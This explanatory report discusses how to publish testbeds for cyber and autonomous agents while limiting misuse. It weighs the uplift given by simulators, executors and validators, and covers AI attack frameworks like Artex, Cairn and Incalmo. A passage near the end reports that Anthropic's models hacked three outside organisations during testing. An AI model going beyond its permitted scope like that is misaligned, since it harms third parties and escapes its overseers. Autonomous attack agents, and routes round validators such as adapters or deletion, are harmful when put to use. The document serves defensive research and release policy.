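# Publishing testbeds for autonomous and cyber agents while limiting misuse

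## What a testbed contains and how it could help an attacker

In research on autonomous agents, a testbed is a simulator, cyber range or benchmark in which an AI agent acts and a program scores the results. A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines for practising attack and defence. In some testbeds the agent attacks or defends a computer network, and in others it controls a vehicle, a robot or industrial equipment. Universities, companies and government laboratories publish many testbeds as open-source code. Some of that code would work just as well outside the laboratory, so a publisher has to consider which parts to simplify, restrict or withhold, and how much the research would lose in each case. For example, a program that sends commands to real machines is much riskier to publish than a file that describes an imaginary network.

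Researchers train agents in testbeds because training on a live network is dangerous. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. It learns partly from mistakes, which would disrupt real users on a working network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, describes the simulator as the standard way to train a network defender for this reason. Speed is another reason to use a simulator. Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, had already built an emulated network (real software on virtual machines) in a cyber range called CRATE, but actions there took too long to train agents on it directly, so they wrote a simulator.

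Publication lets other groups rerun an experiment and find its faults. CybORG is the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, a series of open contests. Hicks and colleagues recount that several groups found fundamental problems in the version from the second challenge. One group issued a corrected edition, and another listed six defects and built a new simulator, Cyberwheel. If CybORG had been closed, the faults would probably have remained, along with the results that depended on them. A shared testbed also lets outsiders compare agents on tasks the agents' makers did not choose.

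Defenders need testbeds for practice, and good practice requires a capable opponent, which complicates publication. Nyberg and colleagues trained agents to attack and to defend. The trained defenders did markedly worse against the trained attacker than against simpler opponents. A publisher who leaves out everything to do with attack therefore gives defenders a weaker testbed to train on.

### The parts of a testbed

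Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simple testbed, models a network as a graph of computers, each with an operating system, a value and planted weaknesses. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes an attacking agent that starts on one infected computer and has only three kinds of action: a local attack, a remote attack, and a connection to another machine. Each weakness has a condition, a probability of success and an outcome, such as a leaked password. The agent earns a reward equal to the value of each computer it takes over, while a basic defender detects and wipes infected machines with fixed probabilities. The simulated computers run no machine code, so no real exploit takes place.

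Nyberg and colleagues note that the attack actions in NASimEmu, another public simulator, correspond directly to modules of Metasploit, a widely used tool for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). An agent's choice in NASimEmu can therefore become a working command on an emulated machine. Software that makes this conversion is called an executor, and CyberBattleSim does not have one.

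From here on, the example is an invented testbed in which a defending agent runs a small water-pumping station and the office network attached to it. The station has a tank, two pumps and a controller that reads the water level and sets the pumps' speed. The office has twelve computers, and one of them, the engineers' workstation, can also reach the controller. The defending agent has to keep the water between two levels and keep intruders out. An attacking agent starts on an ordinary office computer and tries to make the tank overflow.

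| Part | What it does | In the pumping-station testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Describes the simulated network, plant or terrain | A file that lists the tank, the pumps, the twelve computers, their software and their planted weaknesses |
| Simulated dynamics | Compute what happens next | The water level changes each second by (inflow − outflow) ÷ tank area; an attack on a computer succeeds with a set probability |
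| Observations | Give the agent its information | Water level, pump speed, security alerts, the computers found so far |
| Actions | List the agent's choices | "Set pump 1 to half speed", "isolate computer 7", "move to the next host" |
| Executors | Turn an abstract action into working commands | Code that writes "set pump 1 to half speed" in the language of a real pump controller |
| Actuators | Turn the chosen action into an effect | The network connection to the controller, and the motor drive on the pump |
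| Scorer | Checks automatically whether the agent succeeded | A test of whether the tank overflowed |
| Reference solutions | Give a known working answer to each task | A complete sequence of steps from the first office computer to the overflow |
| Logs | Record each run | Every observation, action and result, in order |
| Agent software | Chooses the actions | A trained policy, or a language model with its prompts and tools |

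A testbed doesn't need several of these parts. In the simplest version of the pumping station, "set pump 1 to half speed" changes a number in the simulation, with no executor or real actuator. In the most realistic version, the same action travels over a cable to a controller on a laboratory bench. MITRE's *Caldera for OT*, a toolkit for defenders of industrial plants, is a public counterpart to the executor in that version and already issues native commands in several industrial protocols.

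Some testbeds give agents information that no monitoring tool could reliably supply in practice, such as a flag that marks a computer as compromised. Hicks and colleagues call these observations "magic" and object to them because a defender trained on them will fail in real use. An attacking agent that relies on such information also needs a substitute for it before it can act outside the simulator.

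### Three routes to misuse

An attacker can point the released software at a real target, train an agent on the testbed, or learn a method from it.

An attacker's easiest option is to point the software at a target, and by late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that attackers do this with openly released agent frameworks. These frameworks are not testbeds, but they consist of agent software and executors, and some testbeds include both. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a user gives a framework such as Artex or Cairn a target and an objective, and its agents plan the attack, try possible entry points and adjust when something fails. The FBI reported that some intrusions with Artex went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike saw one group aim Artex at more than 200 organisations in 11 days. *Attackers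 Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team Unit 42, documents the use of Cairn in real breaches. The team counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, provide the best measurement of how much of this capability comes from the executors. They built 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, all with known weaknesses, and compared two ways of using a large language model to attack them. In one, the model wrote its own low-level commands; in the other, their system Incalmo, the model chose broad tasks and specialised programs (the executors) carried them out. With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, Incalmo captured at least one important asset in 37 of the 40 networks, and the best system without executors did so in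 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks when they could use Incalmo's executors.

The gap overstates how much executors alone help, because Incalmo also tracks the network and what the attacker has acquired so far. It was also measured in 2025. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that one existing attack agent improved by a factor of 16 to 25 once its users could plug in models from late 2025. A model that writes correct commands by itself needs an executor less, but for a weak or small model the executor may still provide most of the attack capability.

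Training an agent on the testbed takes more work. The agent can practise on the testbed's dynamics and use the scorer's output as its reward, even if neither component contains attack code. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that even a small computing budget can noticeably improve an attack agent's performance on a benchmark. But a policy trained in a simulator works only with that simulator's observations and actions. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved an attack policy from one simulator to another without retraining, but the policy won often only after they built a layer to translate observations and actions. For the pumping station, an attacker would have to connect the simulated water level to a real sensor reading and each simulated action to a real command. Defenders find this hard too. Hicks and colleagues mention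 a British defence programme that moved a defending agent from a simulator to a realistic system with some success and a great deal of engineering.

A reader can learn a method without running any software, by studying the reference solutions and logs, or just the paper. Happe and colleagues compare building an attack agent to teaching students penetration testing methods, rather than to writing an exploit for a single flaw. Withholding Incalmo's code would have slowed an imitator down, but its central idea, to separate planning from execution, is in the paper's abstract. A scenario can also reveal facts about a real system. If the pumping-station testbed's scenario file had been copied from a real utility's network, it would show an attacker how that network is laid out.

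Reference solutions help honest readers and attackers for the same reason. Singer and colleagues wrote them by hand for ten of their networks and used them to find where existing systems went wrong and to show that those systems completed at most 30% of the necessary tasks. They published the system, the benchmark and all the code, arguing that dual-use security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers and that attackers were already using language models. Happe and colleagues, however, expect the short-term balance to favour attackers. They point out that researchers in this field have often defended publication by saying their prototypes were too weak to be dangerous, a defence that newer models have undermined.

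### Operational uplift

None of these routes shows by itself that a release does harm, because the attacker may have had an equally good tool already. Operational uplift is the increase in someone's ability to cause real harm that a release brings, compared with what that person could do without it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. Multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts per attacker gives a shorter version:

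U = Σₛ [ n₁(s) · p₁(s) · h₁(s) − n₀(s) · p₀(s) · h₀(s) ]

Here s is the attackers' skill level, n is the number of attempts per year at that level, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Subscript 1 means with the release, and subscript 0 means without it. U is the expected extra harm per year.

The sum runs over skill levels because the same file helps some attackers more than others. It saves a week for an expert who could have written the pumping station's executors in that time, but it makes an attack possible for an amateur who could never have written them. Murray and colleagues use a scale from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, and in their nine models AI did not consistently help attackers at one end more than those at the other. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions,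 because the science of AI risk modelling is young and their method has limitations. Their experts' estimates also varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the harm than for the probabilities of success.

That uncertainty about n matters because testbeds measure something closer to p. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that attackers adopt a technology when it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, demands little skill or helps them evade defences. Its cautionary example is phishing. Language models could write convincing fraudulent emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing from 2022 to 2023. Attackers adopted the agent frameworks of 2026 without such a delay. These frameworks are free, run around the clock and need little supervision. They are also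 easy to notice, but that seems not to have deterred attackers, since, as Sabin reports, a thief may only need to get the data out before anyone reacts.

How much a testbed helps an attacker depends heavily on the baseline. Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI as their baseline, which suits their question about AI as a whole. A testbed published at the end of 2026 should instead be compared with what attackers already have, which includes Artex, Cairn and public industrial toolkits. One more mediocre attack agent adds little to these. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models whose weights anyone can download. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users keep modifying the models after downloading them.

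Comparing each release only to the last can also miss how risk accumulates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increments can add up to a large risk that nobody approved, and recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk first. It also notes that studies of this kind of added risk are often called uplift studies. U alone is not enough to decide whether to publish. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework for assessing added risk, but acknowledges that the framework does not weigh that risk against the benefits of release or count what the world loses when a developer keeps something closed.

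### Reconstruction cost

If the publisher of the pumping station testbed removes or disables parts of it to make the release safer, somebody can in principle restore them. The reconstruction cost is the time, skill and money needed to do so.

Some safeguards are easy to remove. If the publisher adds a check that refuses any network address outside the simulation, an attacker with the source code can find and delete it, as Happe and colleagues warn in their discussion of open code. A written warning is weaker still. CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing platform, carried a warning to test only systems that users owned or had authorisation to test, but attackers still used it to automate intrusions. Its owner, the Chinese company ThreatBook, withdrew it in November 2026. By then other users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project, and some independent copies remained online,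 according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It to Automate Attacks* (2026).

Leaving out the executors hinders a deliberate attacker more than a check does, because it leaves the attacker more work. An attacker can delete a check but has to write, test and correct missing software. A check is still useful, mainly for stopping an honest researcher from scanning the wrong network by accident.

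A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose moderately skilled attackers have a combined 1,200 hours a year to spend on attacking real pumping stations. They already use whatever public tools fit. Each attempt starts from the beginning and has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $2 million of harm.

| Invented figures, per attempt | No release | Release with executors | Release with executors and a deletable check | Release without executors |
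|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | 40 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Executors | 160 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours | 130 hours |
| Adapting to the real site | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Total | 300 hours | 120 hours | 121 hours | 240 hours |
| Attempts per year | 4 | 10 | 9.9 | 5 |
| Expected harm per year | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $992,000 | $500,000 |
| Uplift | none | $600,000 | $592,000 | $100,000 |

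The check adds one hour of reconstruction work for an attacker and lowers the uplift by about 1%. Leaving out the executors adds 130 hours and lowers it by five-sixths. Some uplift remains because the release still includes the agent software, and an attacker can learn from its list of actions what the executors have to do.

Assuming that each attempt starts from the beginning makes the release without executors look safer than it is, because software is easy to copy. If one attacker spends the 130 hours and posts the result, everyone else again needs only about 120 hours per attempt, and most of the $600,000 returns. A publisher should therefore estimate how long the work would take the most capable person likely to share it, which may be far less time than the average attacker would need.

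If coding agents halved the hours spent writing software, an attack attempt with nothing released would take 200 hours instead of 300, and the expected harm would rise from $400,000 to $600,000. With the executors released, an attempt would take 110 hours instead of 120, and the expected harm would be about $1,091,000. The release would then add about $491,000, some 18% less than before, because attackers could more easily have written the software themselves.

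## Abstract simulators that contain no attack code

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim without executors or real actuators, the software an agent would need to act on a real network. Microsoft never wrote this software, so the release contains no disabled version for an attacker to re-enable. Someone who wanted to use an agent trained in CyberBattleSim against a real network would have to write it themselves. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the software is to write and how much the trained agent would then add to an attack.

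### One turn in CyberBattleSim

Suppose the scenario is the pumping station's office network, with its twelve computers as the nodes of CyberBattleSim's graph. The record of an invented weakness on computer 7 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Exposed password file |
| Kind | Remote attack |
| Precondition | File sharing is on and the latest update is missing |
| Probability of success | 0.6 |
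| Outcome | Leaks a password for the engineers' workstation |

For example, an attacking agent that controls computer 3 and has discovered computer 7 can name computer 3 as the source, computer 7 as the target, and the exposed password file from computer 7's list of weaknesses. *DefenderBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models on security tasks, writes the same choice as a line of text so that a language model can also play.

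The simulator checks that the agent owns computer 3 and has discovered computer 7. It then tests the precondition against computer 7's properties and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.6, the attack succeeds, and the simulator looks up the outcome and gives the agent the workstation's password. According to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the reward depends on the kind of action, its result and the value of the target, and an agent that tries something impossible loses reward.

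On its next turn, the agent can try to connect to the engineers' workstation. According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), the agent must have discovered the workstation, name a port running the right service, and hold a matching password. If it meets these conditions, it owns the workstation.

Nothing in these two turns would work on a real computer. The record omits the file's location and the request that would fetch it. The agent learns an order in which to try the items on a list, so the publisher could rename the weakness "item 4" without changing what the agent learns. In Microsoft's own example network, the best sequence has about 20 actions, and a first-time human player needs about 50. Because that network never changes, a player can memorise the sequence, which is useless on any other network.

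### Microsoft's claim that abstraction is a safeguard

In 2021 Microsoft wrote that its simulator's abstraction "prohibits direct application to real-world systems" and so guards against misuse of agents trained in it. It also listed the lack of realism, the simulator's main scientific weakness, among the limitations that future contributors could address. Microsoft was therefore inviting others to remove the property it had described as a safeguard.

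The claim is true of direct application, since no real machine would accept "computer 3, computer 7, exposed password file" as a command. Indirect application is harder to rule out. It would require translating observations and actions, and finding a target whose weaknesses resemble the ones on the list.

Saika and colleagues studied part of this problem in 2026 by training an attack policy in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and running it without retraining in two others, CyberBattleSim and the Czech Technical University's NetSecGame. They used a translation layer with two parts. A hand-written part restated each simulator's observations and actions in shared terms, and a learned part corrected for differences in the typical numbers each simulator produces.

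| How the policy played | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.2% | 0% |
| Policy moved without translation | 13.5% | not reported |
| Hand-written translation only | 47.4% | 0% |
| Hand-written and learned translation | 45.2% | 100% |

The NetSecGame figures come from three sets of 500 games, with each game limited to 25 steps. The CyberBattleSim figures come from only 20 games on a chain of computers, where the policy had to take over eight machines to win. In Cyberwheel itself, the policy won 99.1% of games with the hand-written translation and 60.5% with both parts.

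A policy can evidently still work in a different simulator if someone aligns the two carefully, but it can fail completely if the alignment is incomplete. In CyberBattleSim, the policy with only the hand-written translation took over no machines, while random actions took over 2.6 on average. The researchers also knew both simulators thoroughly, and an attacker facing an unfamiliar network would not have that knowledge. They also moved a policy into CyberBattleSim, whereas Microsoft's claim is about moving agents out of it.

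For evidence about more realistic networks, Saika and colleagues compared the mix of action types that their transferred policies chose with the mix chosen by a reference policy on emulated machines. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(a) and Q(a) are the shares of action type a in the two mixes, and M(a) is the average of those shares, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log[Q(a)/M(a)]

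The divergence is zero when the two mixes of actions are identical. The transferred policies scored 0.085 and 0.087. A policy moved without translation scored 0.111 and never won. The improvement in divergence is small, and the measure is weak because it ignores the order of the actions and their targets. An agent that scans a machine and then attacks it has the same mix as one that attacks first and scans later. Saika and colleagues left full emulation results for future work, and they expect trouble from mismatched software versions, delayed feedback and services that behave differently from one run to the next.

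### How NASim acquired an emulator

Another group had already extended an abstract simulator to work with virtual machines. NASim, a public simulator for training attack agents, resembles CyberBattleSim in that its exploits are entries in a scenario file. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the original NASim paper, identifies limited fidelity to real environments as the approach's main weakness. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) added a network of virtual machines, the Metasploit executors mentioned earlier, and software that turns the resulting logs back into observations.

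An agent trained in the simulator then attacked an emulated network of ten virtual machines, all running on one consumer-grade computer. After 17 steps, it had broken into a machine with sensitive data and recovered the data. Connections sometimes dropped and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason, but the agent repeated the action until it worked.

This was a single demonstration under easy conditions. The network came from one of the two scenario descriptions the agent had trained on, there was no defender, and the emulator offered only five exploitable services. The researchers had also chosen the targets and written an executor for every exploit the agent could select. An attacker can modify an open-source simulator just as freely but cannot choose what software the victim runs.

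Even so, the case shows that NASim's abstraction gave limited protection. A small academic team restored the missing parts with standard tools and published them, so anyone who now wants a NASim agent that acts on real software can start from NASimEmu and skip almost all of the reconstruction work. Microsoft's safeguard has the same weakness, because it lasts only until one capable person builds the missing half of CyberBattleSim and shares it.

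### What executors contribute

An attacker benefits from building the missing half only if the first half, the trained agent, is useful. Incalmo provides evidence on this because its language model plans at roughly the same level of abstraction as a NASim agent. The model can choose from five kinds of task, which executors then carry out: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, and copy data out. As the previous section reported, this arrangement captured an important asset in 37 of 40 emulated networks, while the best earlier system did so in 3.

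Singer and colleagues then changed one component at a time, mostly on ten of the networks.

| Change to Incalmo | Result |
|---|---|
| Use any of ten language models as planner | Success in 6 to 9 of 10 networks |
| Hide the stored map of the network and of possible attack paths from the planner | Success in 1 to 5 fewer networks |
| Replace the five broad tasks with 19 specific ones | No success in any network with any model |
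| Replace all the executors with language-model agents | No success in any of 3 networks |

An abstract simulator trains a planner, which turned out to be the easiest part of an attack system to replace. An attacker could therefore take from the simulator only a component that was already abundant in 2025. This is a better argument for publishing CyberBattleSim than the one Microsoft gave, because it still holds after somebody has written the software that the simulator leaves out.

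The 19 specific tasks included ready-made operations, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw, and mirrored the library that the executors draw on. The models had working attack code but still failed everywhere. Much of the executors' value therefore lay in the logic that takes a broad request, picks a suitable exploit for the machine and runs the steps in the right order. A publisher who deletes an executor's exploits but keeps that logic removes the part that is easiest to replace, because Metasploit's library of exploits is public.

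The menu of tasks may explain part of the result that the table seems to link to the executors. Singer and colleagues found that 47% to 90% of the best earlier system's commands were irrelevant to the attack. That is a failure of planning, which a short menu of sensible tasks helps to prevent. Every abstract simulator publishes such a menu, so it could help attackers, but probably only slightly, because security companies and MITRE have published lists of attack stages for years.

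The experiments had limits besides their age. The networks had no defenders, and Incalmo used only known vulnerabilities. The language-model executors ran on Sonnet 3.5 and had at most ten interactions per task. Incalmo could still succeed in all three networks when only one executor was a language model, depending on which executor it was. With a late-2026 model, it might well succeed even if every executor were a language model.

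Singer and colleagues released everything anyway. They also pointed out that human red teams (specialists who attack an organisation with its permission) are too expensive to use often, so a cheap substitute would let more defenders find their own weak points. They wanted other researchers to be able to reproduce the work, and they followed the precedent of earlier attack tools. They told the leading model vendors about their results to let them add safeguards.

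Vendor safeguards can work. One in OpenAI's public interface blocked the attacks and kept Singer and colleagues from testing OpenAI's reasoning models. But a vendor can only restrict models it hosts. Only closed models gave meaningful results in the tests, so an attacker using Incalmo at the time would have needed a model that its vendor could restrict. Better downloadable models would remove that barrier, and Incalmo's executors would still be public.

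### Which projects published their emulators

Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, built *CybORG* from the start with two definitions of every action, one as a change in the simulator's state and the other as a command for a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. An agent could train in the simulator and then act on the virtual machines.

Later descriptions of CybORG disagree about whether outsiders could get the emulator. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that CybORG provides one. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, calls it closed source. Janisch and colleagues report that the emulator was never published, and that CybORG's developers confirmed by email that they had stopped work on it. These accounts could all be true if the developers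 built the emulator but never released it. The public contest page, CAGE (2024), describes CybORG only as a simulation.

Sweden's defence research agency kept its emulator private too. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defending agents in the agency's cyber range, CRATE, against an automated attack tool called Lore. The researchers could not share access to the test network or to Lore, but they published the simulator, the training scenarios, the software that translates security alerts into the simulator's terms, and the logs of every experiment.

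| Project | Simulator | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim | Public | None |
| NASim (2019) | Public | None |
| NASimEmu | Public | Public |
| CybORG | Public | Built but never published |
| MAL Simulator with CRATE | Public | Private, as is the attack tool; logs public |

None of these projects gives misuse as its reason for keeping an emulator private. Without a public emulator, outsiders cannot check the simulator against real software. Groups that used CybORG found and corrected faults in its code, as the previous section described, but had no public emulator to test whether the corrected version behaved like a real network. According to Nyberg and colleagues, Cyberwheel was developed partly in response to complaints about the lack of public emulation tools. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber* (2024) presents Cyberwheel as having both simulation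 and emulation.

### What abstraction costs in validity

An early test in the CybORG paper shows that simulator results can overstate how well agents perform in an emulator. Standen and colleagues trained 21 attacking agents on a network of three computers, and all of them learned to win in the simulator. Each agent then made ten attempts in the emulator, and 139 of the 210 attempts (66%) succeeded. Almost half of the agents won every time, but four never won. One agent failed because it skipped a step needed to get around a firewall. It had probably learned to rely on a detail of the simulator's observations that the emulator did not reproduce.

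Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap comes from how the designer turns the network into a learning problem: what the agent observes, what it can do, how it earns reward, and how long each step lasts. This matters for publication because an emulator closes only the first gap. If the pumping station's defender can choose only between isolating a computer and doing nothing, running the network on real software will not teach it to reset a password.

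Several abstract simulators have this second problem. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CybORG lacks the range of actions that human defenders have. Fixed networks also cause problems. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which defenders did significantly worse on network layouts they had not seen in training.

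The CRATE experiment is the most thorough test of simulator-trained defenders among these projects. The network had 37 virtual machines, and Lore attacked it for two hours at a time, either following a narrow path to one target or exploring widely. In some runs, simulated employees sent email and opened files. A defender could switch a machine off or cut its traffic to other parts of the network. The defender's score combined penalties for machines that Lore had broken into and machines that the defender had made unavailable.

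| Average cost per attack (lower is better) | Narrow attack, no employees | Narrow attack, employees | Wide attack, no employees | Wide attack, employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with 1% alert errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
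| Human operators | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Adding employees roughly doubled the automated defenders' costs in the narrow attack but raised them by at most 15% in the wide attack. The employees' ordinary work produced false alerts at about twice the rate of an idle network, and the agents responded by shutting down healthy machines. Against the narrow attack, every automated defender did worse than no defender at all. The five human operators were much better at ignoring false alerts.

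Training with a 1% error rate in the alerts was the easiest fix in the table and the most effective. It cut the agent's cost by more than half in the narrow attack with employees, from 13,205 to 5,812. The change only added random errors to a simulator that contains no attack code. The first agent therefore failed because its simulator left out alert errors, not because the simulator was abstract.

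### Realism for defenders and realism for attackers

The kinds of realism that helped most in CRATE are of little use to an attacker. A publisher can add false alerts, ordinary users, varied network layouts and a penalty for downtime to an abstract simulator without writing any attack code. Some caution about alerts is sensible, because a real utility's exact detection rules would show an intruder which actions go undetected, and average error rates are enough for training.

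Executors for the defender's actions are also fairly safe to publish. Software that isolates a computer on command helps a defender try a trained agent on a real network, but an intruder would need administrative control of that network to use it. The attacker's executors are risky, so developers can withhold those and still publish the defender's side. The Swedish team released the software that connects its defenders to a network's security alerts but kept Lore private.

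Realistic attacker behaviour is harder to classify. The choice between Lore's two strategies affected the defenders' scores more than any other factor that Nyberg and colleagues varied, and Hicks and colleagues warn that defenders trained against simplistic attackers will be brittle. Research needs this realism, but most of it concerns which machines an attacker targets, in what order and how noisily, all of which a simulator can represent with abstract actions. Given the Incalmo results, a capable abstract planner seems to offer only modest help to attackers who can already use a language model to plan.

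Researchers need working exploits and a one-to-one match between abstract actions and the commands of a public attack tool to check a simulator, but publishing these mainly helps attackers. Researchers can run the check in private and publish the numbers. The CyGIL project, which pairs an emulated network with a simulator, has automated much of this work. Training an attacker in its emulator takes days to weeks, according to *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023). *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes software that generates the simulator from the emulator's data, so that agents trained in the simulator can move back to the emulator. This weakens the protection that abstraction provides, because the agents need no translation layer. Publishers can keep the measured probabilities but give the actions generic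 names, which preserves the simulator's accuracy and makes transfer harder.

However, a measured probability doesn't show why attempts fail, and this can mislead a defender. Suppose the pumping station's designers run the attack on computer 7 in a private cyber range 200 times and it succeeds 120 times. They publish a probability of 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.07. If the failures come from an unreliable network, each attempt is independent, and an attacker who tries three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the failures come from settings that make 40% of such computers immune, the probability stays at 60% however many times the attacker tries the same computer. A defender trained on the wrong assumption will misjudge how urgently to respond to a failed attack. The designers can prevent this by also publishing how often a second attempt succeeds after a first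 has failed, which reveals nothing about how the attack works.

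## Limits on the actions and scenarios a testbed accepts

Unlike an abstract simulator, a testbed with executors or emulated computers can sometimes reach a real machine, so its publisher may want to limit what users and agents can ask it to do. One way is to use an input schema, a formal list of the actions and scenarios the testbed accepts. Code called a validator checks each input against the schema before the testbed acts on it.

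A testbed needs an action schema to limit what the agent can send at each step, because the agent could otherwise name a machine on the internet as its target. It also needs a scenario schema to limit what the user can load at the start. Without one, a user could load a copy of a real utility's network and rehearse an attack on it.

The aim of both schemas is that every accepted input refers only to objects the simulator itself created. If O is the set of objects that the simulator created for the current run, and R(x) is the set of objects that an input x refers to, then the validator should accept x only if

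R(x) ⊆ O

The validator can check this by looking up names in a table, which is much easier than recognising dangerous inputs, because there are many ways to write the same network address.

### A schema for the pumping station

A small schema for the pumping station, with a few valves added to the plant, might look like this:

| Schema | Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Command | "Set pump", "set valve", "isolate computer", "move to host" |
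| Action | Target | A name from the simulator's table of objects for this run |
| Action | Value | 0 to 100 (% of full speed or opening); empty for other commands |
| Scenario | Seed | A whole number from 0 to 999,999 |
| Scenario | Tank area | 10 to 200 square metres |
| Scenario | Pumps and valves | 1 to 4 of each |
| Scenario | Office computers | 5 to 50 |

No field accepts free text, a network address or a file. The seed is the starting number for the random generator that lays out the pipes and the office network. The same settings always produce the same layout, so another group can repeat an experiment using only a few numbers.

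A user could still try many seeds to find a layout that resembles a real network. Twelve computers can be connected in about 165 billion distinct ways, and a million seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of them, so an exact match is unlikely. A rough match might still be good enough for a rehearsal.

Suppose the defending agent sends "set pump", "pump 1", 50. The validator finds "set pump" in the list of commands, finds pump 1 in the table of objects, confirms that it is a pump, and checks that 50 is between 0 and 100. It then passes the action to the simulator, which sets the pump to half speed and recalculates the water level.

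Suppose an agent sends "set pump", "203.0.113.7", 50, where the second value is an IP address reserved for examples. The command is valid, but the table has no object with that name, so the validator rejects the input and returns an error. It would reject "pump 9" for the same reason.

### How a schema fails

Anyone with the source code can delete the validator. Deleting it from a purely simulated pumping station gains an attacker nothing, because the program cannot connect to an outside address such as 203.0.113.7. But in a testbed whose executors can already connect to a real controller, the validator may be the only obstacle to an attack. Publishing the validator only in compiled form would not help much, because language models can convert compiled programs back into source code, as Happe and colleagues point out.

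A single free-text field can make the schema's other limits ineffective. If one of the permitted actions is "run this command", the command can include any address. Testbeds for language models often need such an action, because writing commands is part of what they test. The network around the testbed then determines whether a command reaches a real machine. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and that the company discovered this when it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

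An adapter, a small program that forwards each accepted action on pump 1 to a real pump, circumvents the schema without breaking any of its rules. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a legitimate system of this kind, DroneServer, which gives a language model 98 functions for flying a drone. The same interface controlled both simulated aircraft and real quadcopters. A tidy action schema makes an adapter easier to write because it lists everything the adapter has to translate.

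These weaknesses matter less if the restriction is hard to remove. The table compares three ways to stop users from controlling real pumps. The figures for removing each one are invented, and the first two, for a deletable check and for missing executors, are repeated from earlier.

| How the publisher enforces the limit | What an attacker has to do | Reconstruction cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validator in the released code | Find the check and delete it | 1 hour |
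| No executor for real pumps | Write and test one | 130 hours |
| Validator on the publisher's own server | Rebuild the testbed, or get past the server's security | 400 hours to rebuild |

No study appears to have measured how much misuse a testbed's schema prevents. Researchers could at least measure how long skilled programmers take to make a restricted release act on a test machine outside the simulator. For now, the nearest evidence comes from other products with built-in limits.

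### Speed and altitude limits in satellite receivers

Many civilian satellite-navigation receivers stop working at high speed or altitude so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. The manual for one Trimble receiver gives the limits as 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or 18,000 metres. These are commonly called CoCom limits, after a Western export-control body that disbanded in 1994. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) summarises American rules that use a different threshold and control airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second.

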